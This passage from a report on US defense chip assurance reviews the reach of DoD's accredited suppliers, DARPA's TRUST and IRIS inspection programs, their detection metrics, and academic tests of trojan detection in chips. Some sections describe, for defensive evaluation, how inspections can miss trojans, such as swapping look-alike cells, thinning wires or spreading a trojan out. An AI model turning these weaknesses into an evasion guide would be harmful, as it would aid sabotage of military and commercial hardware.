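GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2025) gives the best figures for estimating how much the accredited supply chain covered. Federal contract records show that DoD bought $1.3 billion of microcircuits from fiscal year 2020 to 2024, and DMEA officials told GAO that over $400 million of this went to accredited suppliers. That is nearly a third, but the records mainly cover what the government buys directly. When DoD buys a missile, the chips inside it do not appear as a separate purchase.

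Accredited suppliers' share would be much smaller, about 2 to 3 percent, if measured against all the chips that DoD and its suppliers bought. The $400 million works out to about $80 million a year, and Cohen estimated in 2007 that DoD and its suppliers bought $3–5 billion of chips annually. The percentage is rough because it compares different periods and omits any accredited chips that contractors bought themselves.

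Better data may not exist. The main federal procurement database lists the United States as the place of manufacture and country of origin for nearly all of the $1.3 billion, yet DoD estimates that 88 percent of microelectronics production and 98 percent of assembly, packaging and testing take place overseas. These figures can both be true because neither database field shows where each component came from. The place of manufacture field shows whether the finished product counts as American under domestic purchasing laws, and the country of origin field names the country that contributed most of its content. A radio assembled in Ohio could therefore be listed as a US product even if it contained chips from Taiwan.

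The database listed the United States as the country of origin for 114 of 115 active F-35 fighter contracts, but DoD learned through the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, that some of the aircraft contained magnets from China. In 2020 DoD began a project to trace the aircraft's suppliers. By April 2025 officials had country-of-origin data on the top two tiers of suppliers for 30,000 of about 40,000 parts, but they estimated that they had such data for less than 10 percent of all the companies that supply components and raw materials for those parts.

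DoD cannot yet identify where all the chips in its equipment were made, mainly because contracts do not require suppliers to provide this information. It therefore cannot reliably calculate how many came from accredited factories. Some DoD officials told GAO that the information was readily available, while others expected that collecting it would be too expensive or that suppliers would refuse. GAO recommended that DoD test a contract requirement to provide it, and DoD agreed.

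### What a clean record can show

In an October 2023 briefing, NDIA credited the trusted program with preventing tampering. Mak's testimony includes no example of accreditation catching a tampered chip or failing to catch one. The main support for NDIA's claim is the clean record that Glum cited.

How much that clean record proves depends on how many chips were inspected and how well. If inspectors took apart 300 randomly chosen chips from accredited suppliers, using a method that finds every trojan, and found none, they could say with 95 percent confidence that no more than about 1 percent of the suppliers' chips had one. If they inspected no chips, the record would also show no trojans, but it would put no limit on how many chips had them. Even a sample of 300 would probably miss a trojan that an adversary had put in a single design for a single weapon.

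DoD has a network of laboratories, the Joint Federated Assurance Center, that could look for such changes. In 2016 its work included examining suspicious parts that police had seized or that had failed in the field. Such cases can expose counterfeits, but they are not a random sample of chips from accredited factories. Coleman's panel found that DoD programs were often unaware of the laboratories and that the center lacked the resources to help programs assess the risks of their parts.

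Secrecy makes the record still harder to interpret, because DoD might not disclose a tampered chip if it found one. The main audits are also partly restricted. DoD considered some information in GAO's full report of April 2015 too sensitive to publish, which is why Mak's testimony left out details about the alternatives to IBM. In October 2020, the DoD Office of Inspector General announced an evaluation of the move away from Trusted Foundry. It finished the evaluation in May 2022 but restricts access to the full report, so outsiders cannot check the evidence behind the findings.

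The clean record makes it less likely that large numbers of chips from accredited factories were sabotaged to fail early, because engineers would probably have noticed the pattern during repairs, even without looking for trojans. A dormant circuit that nobody has triggered would leave no such pattern.

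## Comparing a finished chip with its layout file: DARPA's TRUST program

Finding a dormant circuit before it is triggered requires examining the chip itself. In October 2007 DARPA awarded the first contracts for TRUST in Integrated Circuits, a program to make such examinations fast and to measure how well they work. The program was for chips from factories that DoD had not accredited. DARPA did not intend it to replace Trusted Foundry, as Defense One reported. The eventual goal was to give program managers a number for how far they could trust a chip, to weigh alongside its cost and availability.

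Wilt and colleagues, who developed the program's measurements, assumed that the adversary could alter the chip and asked whether an inspector would find the change. Security analysts often start instead by estimating how likely an attacker is to get in. Collins (2007), in *DARPA “TRUST in IC’s” Effort*, described the adversary as a nation with a modern chip industry and the talent, staff and patience to do the United States significant harm. According to DARPA's *TRUST*, the program's web page, inspectors were to look for any change from the design, whether or not it was malicious. They therefore did not have to work out what an unfamiliar circuit was for, but had to deal with many harmless differences.

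Collins's briefing repeated the Defense Science Board's warning about reverse engineering, but it listed reverse engineering at a reasonable cost and speed as the first of the program's technical challenges. So TRUST was partly a test of whether the Board's warning would remain true.

### Teams, tasks and contracts

DARPA set up three government teams to test the contractors' methods. MIT Lincoln Laboratory led the red team, which played the adversary. The University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute made the test articles, a common set of chips and software for all the contractors to examine. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, where Wilt and colleagues worked, defined the measurements.

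Raytheon integrated the contractors' work and also developed inspection methods with BAE Systems, the design-software company Cadence and two smaller firms. Another company, Luna, worked on FPGAs. A fourth group, which included the Information Sciences Institute, studied X-ray inspection, so the institute both made test articles and helped develop a method for inspecting chips.

Collins (2008), in *Trust in Integrated Circuits*, divided the work into three tasks:

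- **Design.** Contractors had to show that nobody had added anything to a custom chip's design before it reached the factory. Collins thought this was perhaps the hardest task, because design tools generally do not look for additions. One partial remedy was to run the design through tools from different vendors and compare the results.
- **Foundry.** Contractors had to show that a chip from an untrusted factory matched its layout file.
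- **FPGAs.** Contractors had to show that a configuration file contained only the specified functions, that it had loaded correctly and that nobody had changed it afterward. At the time, nobody could check a configuration file without relying on the FPGA's vendor.

Defense Industry Daily's *Secure Semiconductors* lists the main contracts. Raytheon received $11.9 million for the first phase in October 2007, $10.7 million for the second in December 2008 and $10.7 million for the third in February 2010. The University of Southern California received a $13 million contract for test articles. DARPA received 29 proposals for the inspection work but only one for the test articles.

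These four contracts total $46.3 million, slightly less than DoD budgeted for Trusted Foundry in fiscal year 2010 alone. The full cost of TRUST was higher, because this sum excludes the red team, the metrics team and the other lead contractors.

### From a chip to a list of differences

In the foundry task, the inspector has a layout file that is assumed to be clean and a chip that may not match it. The inspector first takes the chip apart by removing one layer, photographing the next with a scanning electron microscope, and repeating this down to the transistors. The chips that concerned DARPA had nine or more layers and were made at the 90 nm node or newer. DARPA also funded tools that etch the chip with an ion beam while a microscope photographs it.

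Each picture covers a tiny area, so software stitches thousands of them together. Spending more time on each pixel reduces noise but lengthens the whole scan. The University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) lists settings of 3.2 and 32 microseconds per pixel, a tenfold difference in scanning time.

Next, software identifies the transistors, wires and vias (vertical connections between layers), traces how they connect, and produces a netlist of the chip as built. Another program derives a netlist from the layout file. Wilt and colleagues also wanted the reconstruction to include the doped regions, where the factory adds impurities to the silicon to make transistors work. These regions are hard to see in ordinary microscope images.

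The software then lines up the two versions. It first corrects for any rotation, stretching or slight shift in the pictures, then pairs each element on the chip with its counterpart in the file.

Many of the remaining differences are harmless, such as the foundry's filler metal and polishing holes. The software has to discount these, but it also has to check what any extra metal connects to, because an adversary could disguise a working wire as filler.

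The software flags any unexplained difference as an added, missing or altered element, and an analyst examines each flag. If no trusted layout file exists, the inspector can compare the chip with a "golden" chip, one already known to be good. The University of Florida's method thins both chips from the back and compares their images.

This process destroys the chip, and DARPA wanted contractors to take apart only one. To draw conclusions about the others, they needed a nondestructive way to show that the chips were the same, such as X-rays or electromagnetic measurements. Another technical challenge Collins listed for the program was checking that all the chips on a single wafer are identical.

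### What counts as a successful inspection

DARPA judged each method by its detection rate, which is the share of altered transistors it finds, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of unaltered transistors it wrongly flags.

Collins's 2007 briefing used a small example to show why both are needed. A chip has a million transistors, of which 2,048 form an adder, a circuit that adds numbers, and two of the transistors in the adder are malicious. One test examines individual transistors, finds one of the two and wrongly flags four others. Its detection rate is 50 percent and its false-alarm rate is 4 in a million. A second test shows that the adder gives wrong answers but not which transistors are responsible, so it flags the whole adder. Its detection rate is 100 percent, but it also flags 2,046 good transistors, about 500 times as many false alarms as the first test.

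For the foundry task, the first-phase goal was to examine a chip of 100,000 transistors in 480 hours, counting both human and machine time. The contractors had to find 90 percent of the altered transistors and wrongly flag no more than 1 in 1,000 of the others. The goals for the design task were the same except that the detection rate was 80 percent.

Tatum (2015), in *Exploration of Digital Circuits and Transistor-Level Testing in the DARPA TRUST Program*, a master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, gives goals for all three phases, based on a DARPA presentation from 2007:

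| Goal | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors examined | 100,000 | 1 million | 50 million |
| Detection rate | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| False-alarm rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Hours allowed | 480 | 240 | 120 |

The 80 percent in the first column matches the design task, not the foundry task, so the later detection goals may also be for the design task. By the third phase, contractors would have had to examine transistors 2,000 times as fast as in the first.

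The false-alarm goal became stricter as the chips got larger. Multiplying the target rate by the number of transistors gives about 100 false flags per chip in each of the first two phases and 50 in the third. An analyst would therefore have had no more false flags to check on the later chips, even though they had up to 500 times as many transistors.

### How large a test has to be

A method could do well in a small test by luck. Wilt and colleagues therefore worked out how large a test would need to be to establish each rate with 90 percent confidence. For a method that can single out individual transistors, their two formulas are:

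- Upper bound on the false-alarm rate = BETAINV(C, n + 1, N − n + 1)
- Lower bound on the detection rate = BETAINV(1 − C, m + 1, M − m + 1)

Here C is the confidence level, N is the number of transistors examined and n is the number of false alarms. M is the number of altered transistors and m is how many of them the method found. BETAINV is a spreadsheet function based on the beta distribution, which in these formulas shows how plausible each possible rate is after the test, assuming all rates were equally plausible before it.

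With no false alarms, the first formula simplifies to 1 − 0.1^(1/(N + 1)) at 90 percent confidence. This is just under 0.001 when N is 2,302, so testing 2,302 unaltered transistors without a false alarm is enough to establish the first-phase rate of 1 in 1,000.

If the method finds every altered transistor, the second formula becomes 0.1^(1/(M + 1)). Finding 21 out of 21 gives a lower bound of 90.1 percent, which meets the goal, while 20 out of 20 gives 89.6 percent, which just misses it.

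The formulas also show how many errors a larger test can tolerate. On a chip of 100,000 transistors, a method could raise up to 87 false alarms and still meet the goal. The limit is below 100 because the bound leaves a margin for chance. The method would also have to find at least 913 of 1,000 altered transistors.

A method that can only narrow a change down to a group of transistors needs a larger test. A test on one chip of 100,000 transistors could establish the false-alarm rate only if each group had fewer than 43 transistors and the test produced no false alarms. A method that gives one result for the whole chip, such as comparing its overall electrical signature with a reference, would have to pass about 2,300 good chips without a false alarm.

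These calculations estimate how a method performs on changes like those in the test, but an adversary can look for a kind of change that the test did not include. If misses were independent, a method with a 90 percent detection rate would miss all ten transistors in a ten-transistor trojan only once in 10 billion cases. But if the method can't detect that kind of change at all, it will miss all ten every time. Collins's list of unsolved problems included determining how independent the measurements are.

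### The same false-alarm rate on an AI chip

Advanced chips can have more than 100 million transistors per square millimeter, according to Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. At that density, an 800-square-millimeter chip, about the size of the largest single-piece AI processors, has 80 billion transistors.

TRUST's first-phase rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 80 million false flags on such a chip. At one minute per flag, an analyst would need 1.3 million hours, or nearly 700 years of full-time work, to check them all. If an adversary added a trojan of 1,000 transistors and the inspection found 900 of them, only about 1 flag in 89,000 would be real.

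The third-phase rate of 1 in a million would leave 80,000 false flags, which would take one analyst about eight months to work through. DARPA's goals allowed 50–100 flags per chip, which would require a rate of about 1 in a billion. Showing with 90 percent confidence that a method achieves that rate would require testing it on about 2.3 billion unaltered transistors without a single false alarm.

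There could be fewer places to check than flags, because one flaw in an image can produce many neighboring flags. Software could group these, or rank isolated flags below clusters that form a connected circuit. But such shortcuts give an adversary a reason to spread a trojan out.

### What DARPA published about the results

Contractors had to meet DARPA's "go/no-go" goals for each phase for the work to continue. Raytheon won contracts for the second and third phases, which suggests that DARPA was satisfied with the earlier work. However, DARPA's program page, the two 2008 papers and Tatum's thesis do not give measured detection or false-alarm rates. They also do not show whether the contractors met the goals, how long their inspections took or which test trojans they missed. DARPA followed TRUST with IRIS, a program that included chips whose original design is unavailable.

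In a thesis, Tatum, then an Air Force lieutenant, tested netlist matching, the main comparison in the foundry task. Tatum drew three simple logic gates in design software, derived netlists from their circuit diagrams and layouts, and ran a standard Cadence tool to check whether the netlists matched.

The tool missed some differences that could matter. Before comparing the netlists, it discarded parasitic capacitance, the unwanted storage of charge between nearby wires, although too much of it can make a circuit fail. Tatum also connected two gates in four versions, using wires of different lengths and widths, and all four produced the same netlist. This kind of check could therefore miss sabotage that thins a wire so that it wears out early but leaves its connections unchanged. An inspector who also compares the wires' shapes with the layout file has a better chance of noticing the change.

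The tool also raised false alarms. It reported a mismatch when Tatum renamed an output pin from Y to Z, and when two gates did the same job with different internal wiring. The second problem is less serious in the foundry task, because the factory is supposed to reproduce the layout exactly.

Tatum tested no manufactured chips, and a planned test on larger circuits failed because the laboratory lacked the right software libraries. Tatum also used the Cadence tool in place of TRUST's own software, which may have handled these cases better. The thesis is therefore better evidence about the limits of netlists in general than about TRUST.

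### A public test on four chips

The best public measurements come from *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), a later study by Puschner, Moos and colleagues in Germany and Belgium. They compared the cells in four real chips with the chips' layout files. Cells are the small ready-made blocks that design software arranges to build a circuit. A typical cell is a logic gate made of several transistors.

The researchers could not insert trojans into finished chips, so they changed the layout files. One team altered ten cells in each file, and another searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were. In four of the ten cases, the chip had a working cell where the file showed only filler. In the other six, the chip's working cell differed from the one in the file. As Puschner and colleagues explain, the test assumes that the original layout is clean, so it covers tampering during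 manufacture and transport but not during design.

The second team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed only the bottom layer, which contains the cells. This is much less work than removing all the layers, but it would miss a change made only to the wiring above. The picture of the 65 nm chip alone combined 4,225 microscope images, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*.

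Software then cut out the image of each cell. To find added cells, it looked for vias where the file showed filler. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with another that had the same label. The table below gives the results, along with those from *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026), which reanalyzed the same images with a different method.

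| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Imaging time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Computing time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Added cells found, Puschner and colleagues | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False flags for added cells, Puschner and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
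| Replaced cells found, Puschner and colleagues | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False flags for replaced cells, Puschner and colleagues | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Replaced cells found, Dorschel and colleagues | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False flags for replaced cells, Dorschel and colleagues | 30 | More than 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false flags among 3.4 million cells, or about 1 in 6,600. That is well within TRUST's first-phase rate, although the two aren't strictly comparable because TRUST's rate counts transistors rather than cells. Dust and debris affected 161 cells. The researchers expected a clean room, a better microscope and improved software to reduce the errors.

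Ten changes per chip is a small test, though. By the formula of Wilt and colleagues, finding 10 out of 10 establishes with 90 percent confidence only that the detection rate is at least 81 percent. Finding 7 out of 10, as on the 28 nm chip, lowers that bound to about 49 percent.

The study shows that an academic laboratory can compare about a square millimeter of a 28 nm chip with its layout in under two days, not counting sample preparation. At that pace, one microscope would need more than three years to photograph 800 square millimeters, and the smaller features on an AI chip would probably slow it down.

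### Cells that look the same

Puschner and colleagues could not tell whether they had missed three cells at 28 nm because the images were poor or because the cells were too similar. Dorschel and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations. They averaged images of up to 50 examples of each cell type, which removed most of the noise, and compared the positions of the vias. Their software flagged a cell if it matched another type clearly better than the type named in the layout file.

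This method found all 24 replaced cells. It raised fewer false flags than the earlier method at 90 and 28 nm, but at 65 nm it misidentified bright spots in the images as vias and raised more than 5,000. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods, since the two tend to fail for different reasons.

They also found that some cells with different functions look the same, or almost the same, from the back of the chip. All four chips had such cells, and the problem was worst at 28 nm. Better images of the same kind would not solve it. They expect cells to become harder to tell apart at newer nodes, though they base this on only four chips.

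The 24 replaced cells were chosen at random. An adversary who knew which cells look alike could swap those instead. Dorschel and colleagues produced processor layouts in which a few such swaps disable a security check, though they did not manufacture the altered chips. The statistical bounds that TRUST used have this weakness, because a perfect score on random changes is little evidence that a method would catch changes an adversary has picked to be invisible.

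The designer can largely prevent this problem by not using the cells that look alike. In a test at 28 nm, leaving out nine types of cell increased the chip's area by only 0.013 percent and its power use by only 0.022 percent. But the designer has to do this before the chip goes to the factory. If a chip already contains such cells, an inspector would need more expensive imaging that reveals doping, and even that might distinguish only some of them.

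### Looking inside with X-rays

An electron microscope images only the surface of a chip, so inspectors have to destroy the chip to see what is underneath. X-rays pass through the chip, so if they could show enough detail, inspectors could examine the same chips that go into use.

TRUST included early X-ray work. DARPA later funded a project called Expose, which the USC Information Sciences Institute, a participant, describes as the first of its kind to develop three-dimensional chip inspection with high-resolution X-rays. IARPA's RAVEN program also sought faster ways to image advanced chips.

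The sharpest images come from the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, which uses a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. No X-ray lens can focus finely enough to show the smallest parts of a chip, so the researchers move the sample through the beam in tiny steps and record how it scatters the X-rays at each point. A computer then reconstructs the image. They reached a resolution of 15 nm in 2017 and 4 nm in 2024 by taking many short exposures and correcting for a wobble in the beam.

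The researchers made the 4 nm image from a sample less than 5 micrometers across, which they had cut from a commercial 7 nm chip. According to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024), collecting the data took 40 hours, though a synchrotron upgrade could in theory cut that to an hour. A square millimeter has room for about 50,000 samples of that size, so imaging them all would take nearly six years even at an hour each.

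X-raying a flat chip at an angle avoids cutting out a sample. The institute did this with a 16 nm chip and reached a resolution of 18.9 nm. However, the angle leaves gaps in the data. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) reports that features remained ambiguous along the chip's depth even after 2,000 scans. This is a problem because rebuilding a netlist requires knowing which layer each wire is in. Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz (2025), in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, still list imaging of fully intact chips as one of the method's main advantages over electron microscopes.

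Most inspectors do not have a synchrotron, but *Nanoscale Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits using a Scanning Electron Microscope* (2022) describes an alternative that fits in a laboratory. It aims a microscope's electron beam at a metal target to create a tiny source of X-rays. The instrument imaged 160 nm features in six layers of a chip, which is far too coarse to show the transistors in an AI processor.

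## Working out what an undocumented chip does: DARPA's IRIS program

TRUST gave inspectors a clean layout file to compare with each chip. DoD has no such file for most of the chips it uses, because makers of off-the-shelf parts keep their designs secret. DoD may also have lost the documents for custom chips in decades-old weapons. In September 2010, according to Defense Industry Daily, DARPA invited proposals for Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits (IRIS), a program to work out what such chips do.

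DARPA's *IRIS Test Article Generation* (2011), a contracting notice, gives the program's goals as deriving a chip's function, determining "unambiguously" whether anyone has maliciously modified it, and estimating how long it will last. DARPA wanted methods that leave the chip intact. It planned to pass them to government laboratories or other suitable organizations, which would inspect chips for the rest of DoD.

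The word "unambiguously" set a demanding standard. An inspector with a layout file can flag every difference from it, but an inspector without one has to judge from a circuit's function whether it belongs in the chip. For example, a circuit that lets an outside device read the chip's memory could be a backdoor or a test port that the maker uses to find defects, and the gates would be the same in both cases. However, *IRIS*, DARPA's web page for the program, assumes that analysts have "limited operational specifications", so they know roughly what the chip is supposed to do.

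### What the program covered and cost

DARPA wanted better imaging of chips, software that recognizes the devices in the images, and ways to work out how those devices connect. It described the connection problem as NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case exactly and quickly. The program covered analog chips as well as digital ones.

Depending on their task, contractors received finished custom chips, design files for custom chips or design files for FPGAs. Design files matter because an engineer who buys another company's module without its source code has much the same problem as the owner of an undocumented chip.

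The USC Information Sciences Institute made the test articles, as it had for TRUST. USC Viterbi's *Good Chip, Bad Chip, Evil Chip* (2011) reported that the institute would deliver about ten designs in three years. The institute received $6.6 million in February 2011 and $8.4 million in August 2012. Both awards have the same contract number, so the second figure may include the first. Either way, each realistic test design cost roughly $1 million.

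Other awards were smaller. Case Western Reserve University received $2.3 million, according to DARPA's *Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits (IRIS)* (2011). For the third phase, DARPA's *Integrity and Reliability of Integrate CircuitS (IRIS)* (2016) lists $2.3 million for Boeing, with an option for $2.1 million more, and DARPA awarded the University of Southern California another $0.7 million. Arizona Board of Regents' *Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits (IRIS) Phase III* lists a grant of $264,184 that ran until May 2018. Without Boeing's option, the awards total $14–21 million. The full cost was higher because this total leaves out other contractors.

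DARPA's program page and award notices for IRIS do not give target detection rates, false-alarm rates or inspection times like those for TRUST. They also do not report how well the contractors' methods worked.

### A laser through the back of the chip

One of the program's tools was the Advanced Scanning Optical Microscope from SRI International, a research institute in California. According to DARPA (2014), the microscope scans a chip with a very narrow infrared laser beam to reveal how the chip is built and what its circuits do.

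The method uses an infrared laser because silicon blocks visible light but lets infrared through. Layers of metal cover the transistors at the front of a chip, so the operator exposes the back and ideally thins or polishes it. The laser light passes through the silicon, reflects off the transistors and the lowest wires, and returns to a detector. Software records the brightness at each point and assembles a picture.

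This kind of microscope can also show a circuit's activity if the operator runs the chip while the laser rests on one spot. The electric charge in a working transistor slightly changes how much light it reflects, so the reflected light flickers as the transistor switches. The operator can compare the flicker with the chip's inputs to work out what that part of the circuit responds to. The operator can also use the laser to heat a spot slightly and see whether the chip's behavior changes.

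Light's wavelength limits the detail a microscope can resolve. The smallest resolvable feature is about λ/(2NA), where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. NA cannot exceed the refractive index of the material in front of the lens, which is 1 for air and about 3.5 for silicon. IRIS researchers used a 1,340 nm laser in one investigation. At that wavelength, the limit is about 670 nm through air and 190 nm with a lens pressed against the silicon.

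DARPA wrote that the microscope probes circuits "at nanometer levels" and reveals their function at the level of transistors. That is plausible for older chips, which are common in weapons. But on a chip with 100 million transistors per square millimeter, a spot 190 nm across would cover about three transistors. The operator could tell that something in the spot was switching, but not easily which transistor. The microscope is therefore better suited to investigating a suspicious area than to recovering a whole modern circuit.

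Some chips are also hard to image. Slides from a Chaos Computer Club congress talk describe a separate, low-cost project, also called IRIS, that photographs chips from the back with an infrared camera. Its developers found that heavily doped silicon, which Intel uses, scatters too much of the light, and that the method does not work through plastic packages. They concluded that manufacturers must design chips for inspection. A laboratory can remove the plastic, usually with acid, and keep the circuit working, but the part may then be unfit for use in a weapon.

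DARPA published one case in which researchers used such tools on a faulty chip. According to DARPA (2014), a Navy laboratory, an Air Force laboratory and the USC institute examined a chip that behaved erratically, found the exact design fault and corrected it by altering the circuit with the 1,340 nm laser. Engineers would normally make such a repair with an ion beam, which can destroy the chip. The laser left the chip working and usable as evidence. The case is good evidence that the tools can diagnose a known fault, but a dormant trojan would give the team no symptom to trace. It also showed that an inspector with this equipment can change a chip as well as examine it.

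### From a list of gates to adders and registers

Even a complete netlist is not enough to explain what a chip does, because it may list hundreds of thousands of unnamed logic gates with no sign of which ones work together. *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses* (Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues, 2014) presents algorithms that group the gates into familiar units such as adders, counters and registers.

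A small example shows the principle. Suppose a netlist includes these five gates, where an XOR gate outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1:

- n1 = p XOR q
- n2 = n1 XOR r
- n3 = p AND q
- n4 = n1 AND r
- n5 = n3 OR n4

The software calculates n2 and n5 for every combination of the three inputs:

| p | q | r | n2 | n5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
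| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output n2 is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, and n5 is 1 when at least two are. These are the sum and the carry from adding three binary digits, so the five gates form a full adder, the building block of larger adders. The software would also recognize a full adder built from different gates, because the table would be the same.

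Next, suppose the software finds four full adders, each passing its carry to the next. Together they add two four-bit numbers, and the direction of the carries shows which digit is the lowest. Four flip-flops, which each store one bit, hold the sum and share a control signal, so the software labels them a four-bit register. The register's outputs feed back into the adder. The analyst now has two blocks to study instead of 24 elements, and can see that the circuit keeps a running total.

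The software still has to confirm that the adder gives the right answer for every combination of inputs. A four-bit adder has nine input bits, counting the first carry, so there are 512 combinations to check. A 64-bit adder has 129 input bits and far too many combinations to try one by one, so reverse engineers use a solver, a program that either proves that two circuits always give the same output or finds a combination for which they differ.

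Suppose an adversary adds a few gates that freeze the register when the total is 1101 and the next input is 0110. These gates match nothing in the software's library, so they stay unlabeled, which gives the analyst a reason to look at them.

This narrows the search only if the software can label most of the ordinary gates. Subramanyan and colleagues identified the function of more than 45 percent of the gates in every test circuit, and 93 percent in the best case, without manual work. Their algorithms also covered 68 percent of a large commercial-style system-on-chip with more than 375,000 logic elements. That leaves about 120,000 elements for a person to explain. A trojan of 1,000 transistors would be about 250 simple gates, or 1 in 480 of the remaining elements.

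A label also does not prove that a circuit is harmless. A trojan that waits for a set date might use a counter to keep time, and the software would correctly label it a counter, like the legitimate ones. Subramanyan and colleagues therefore presented their algorithms as a way to help a human analyst find trojans.

### How long a chip will last

IRIS's reliability work addressed worn-out chips and sabotage that makes a chip fail early without adding a circuit. DARPA listed four ways chips age. Two of them, negative bias temperature instability and hot carrier injection, gradually change how a transistor switches. In the third, time-dependent dielectric breakdown, a transistor's thin insulating layer fails. In the fourth, electromigration, current slowly moves the metal atoms in a wire until the wire breaks.

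Engineers commonly speed up aging by running chips hot. For a process that follows the Arrhenius equation, the speed-up is exp[(E/k)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)], where E is the energy needed to set off the process, k is Boltzmann's constant, and T₁ and T₂ are the normal and test temperatures in kelvins. With a typical E of 0.7 electronvolts, raising the temperature from 55°C to 125°C speeds up aging about 78 times, so a 1,000-hour test represents nearly nine years of use.

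The test still needs many chips if engineers rely on statistics alone. To show with 90 percent confidence that no more than 1 percent of a batch will fail within nine years, they must test 230 chips with no failures. DoD may own only a few hundred of an old custom part, and the test uses up much of each chip's life. DARPA therefore wanted models of how chips physically age, so that detailed measurements on a few chips could replace pass-or-fail results from many. Such a model predicts the life of the rest of the batch only if all the chips were made the same way. A saboteur could make some of them differently, or a seller could mix in counterfeits.

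### From DARPA to the military's laboratories

In September 2014, SRI delivered its microscope to the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Crane, Indiana. The laboratory planned to use it for forensic work, including analysis of chips that law enforcement had confiscated. DARPA announced the transfer as a step against counterfeits, which are easier to detect than a trojan in a new, authentic part.

By December 2014, DARPA had also connected Navy and Air Force researchers through a "virtual lab". They could share chip-design software and the very large files that inspections produce, and use a website to communicate with IRIS contractors at universities and companies. DARPA gave the contractors test chips, which they ran under the loads of normal use.

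Crane is one of the laboratories in the Joint Federated Assurance Center, which helps weapons programs with software as well as hardware. "Federated" means the laboratories still belong to the Navy, the Air Force and other parts of DoD, so the center coordinates experts and equipment it does not own. This saves DoD from buying duplicates of rare equipment, but program managers have to know the service exists to use it.

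Coleman's panel found in 2023 that many did not, and that the center was short of resources. The panel added that DoD buys whole systems rather than components, and that there is no guidance on how doubts about one chip should affect a decision about the system around it. Even an excellent inspection report might therefore not change what DoD buys.

The center can also lack the information it needs. DoD's military GPS program required its vendors to give their complete chip designs to the program and the center. But the files lacked some critical modules because the vendors had licensed them from other companies under confidentiality agreements. This limited the center's ability to rebuild the designs and verify them independently.

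### How well the science holds up

*SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 187 peer-reviewed papers on hardware reverse engineering. Of these, 87 dealt mainly with getting a netlist from a chip, 77 with interpreting a netlist and 23 with FPGAs. It shows that much remained unsolved at the end of 2025, seven years after the last IRIS grant listed above.

Researchers still generally destroy a chip to recover its netlist, despite IRIS's aim of leaving it intact. They usually need several copies, because a mistake in removing a layer is irreversible. Dust, uneven etching and blurred images cause errors that carry over into the netlist, yet almost all the algorithms for interpreting netlists assume there are none. In the example above, one misread wire could make a full adder appear as gates that match nothing in the library, so a harmless circuit would look suspicious.

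Most research on interpretation deals with the early steps, which divide the gates into groups and identify units such as adders. Few researchers have tried to recover a chip's complete algorithm. The last step, deciding what that algorithm is for, matters most for telling a backdoor from a test port. The only published approach to this step is manual analysis by experts.

The published work is also far behind current manufacturing. Most of the papers that include the node studied chips made at 180 to 28 nm, nodes that factories introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four studied chips at 22 nm or below, and another 39 do not include the node. The gap matters less for old weapons than for AI chips, which are made at nodes several generations beyond 22 nm.

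FPGAs are difficult because their makers keep the format of the configuration file secret. Karadağ and colleagues compared 16 attempts to decode these formats. Most were claimed or implied to be 100 percent accurate, but often in tests on tiny designs, such as a three-bit adder or a single full adder. Many also depend on design software that AMD stopped developing in 2013, so they do not work on AMD's newer devices.

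The reviewers then tried to repeat published results. Only 31 of the 187 papers claimed to provide artifacts, such as software or chip images. Two of these papers shared an artifact, so there were 30 in total. The reviewers obtained 24 in full and one in part. These included 20 software tools, all of which ran, but only six ran without problems.

Eighteen papers came with a working tool and a result specific enough to test. The reviewers reproduced at least some key results for seven of them, which is 39 percent of those they could test and 4 percent of all 187 papers. The lower figure mainly reflects how little researchers share. Most failures happened because netlists, images or scoring software were missing, so they do not show that the original results were wrong. The reviewers might have reproduced more with more time and support, since they spent an average of about six hours on each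 artifact and did not ask the original researchers for help.

The secrecy is partly due to legal limits. Licenses and confidentiality agreements can prevent researchers from publishing chip images, and European export rules may treat reverse-engineering software as having military uses. Karadağ and colleagues want chip companies to supply reference designs that researchers can legally share, with verified layouts and netlists, so that different methods can be tested on the same designs. DARPA funded something similar when it gave all its contractors the same test articles.

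The review covers only published research, and government laboratories may have better methods that they keep secret. But Coleman's panel, which included the NSA's head of hardware reverse engineering, found that the national security community also lacked the tools, standards, techniques and workforce to deal comprehensively with the most advanced chips.

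## Tagging chips to prove their origin: DARPA's SHIELD program

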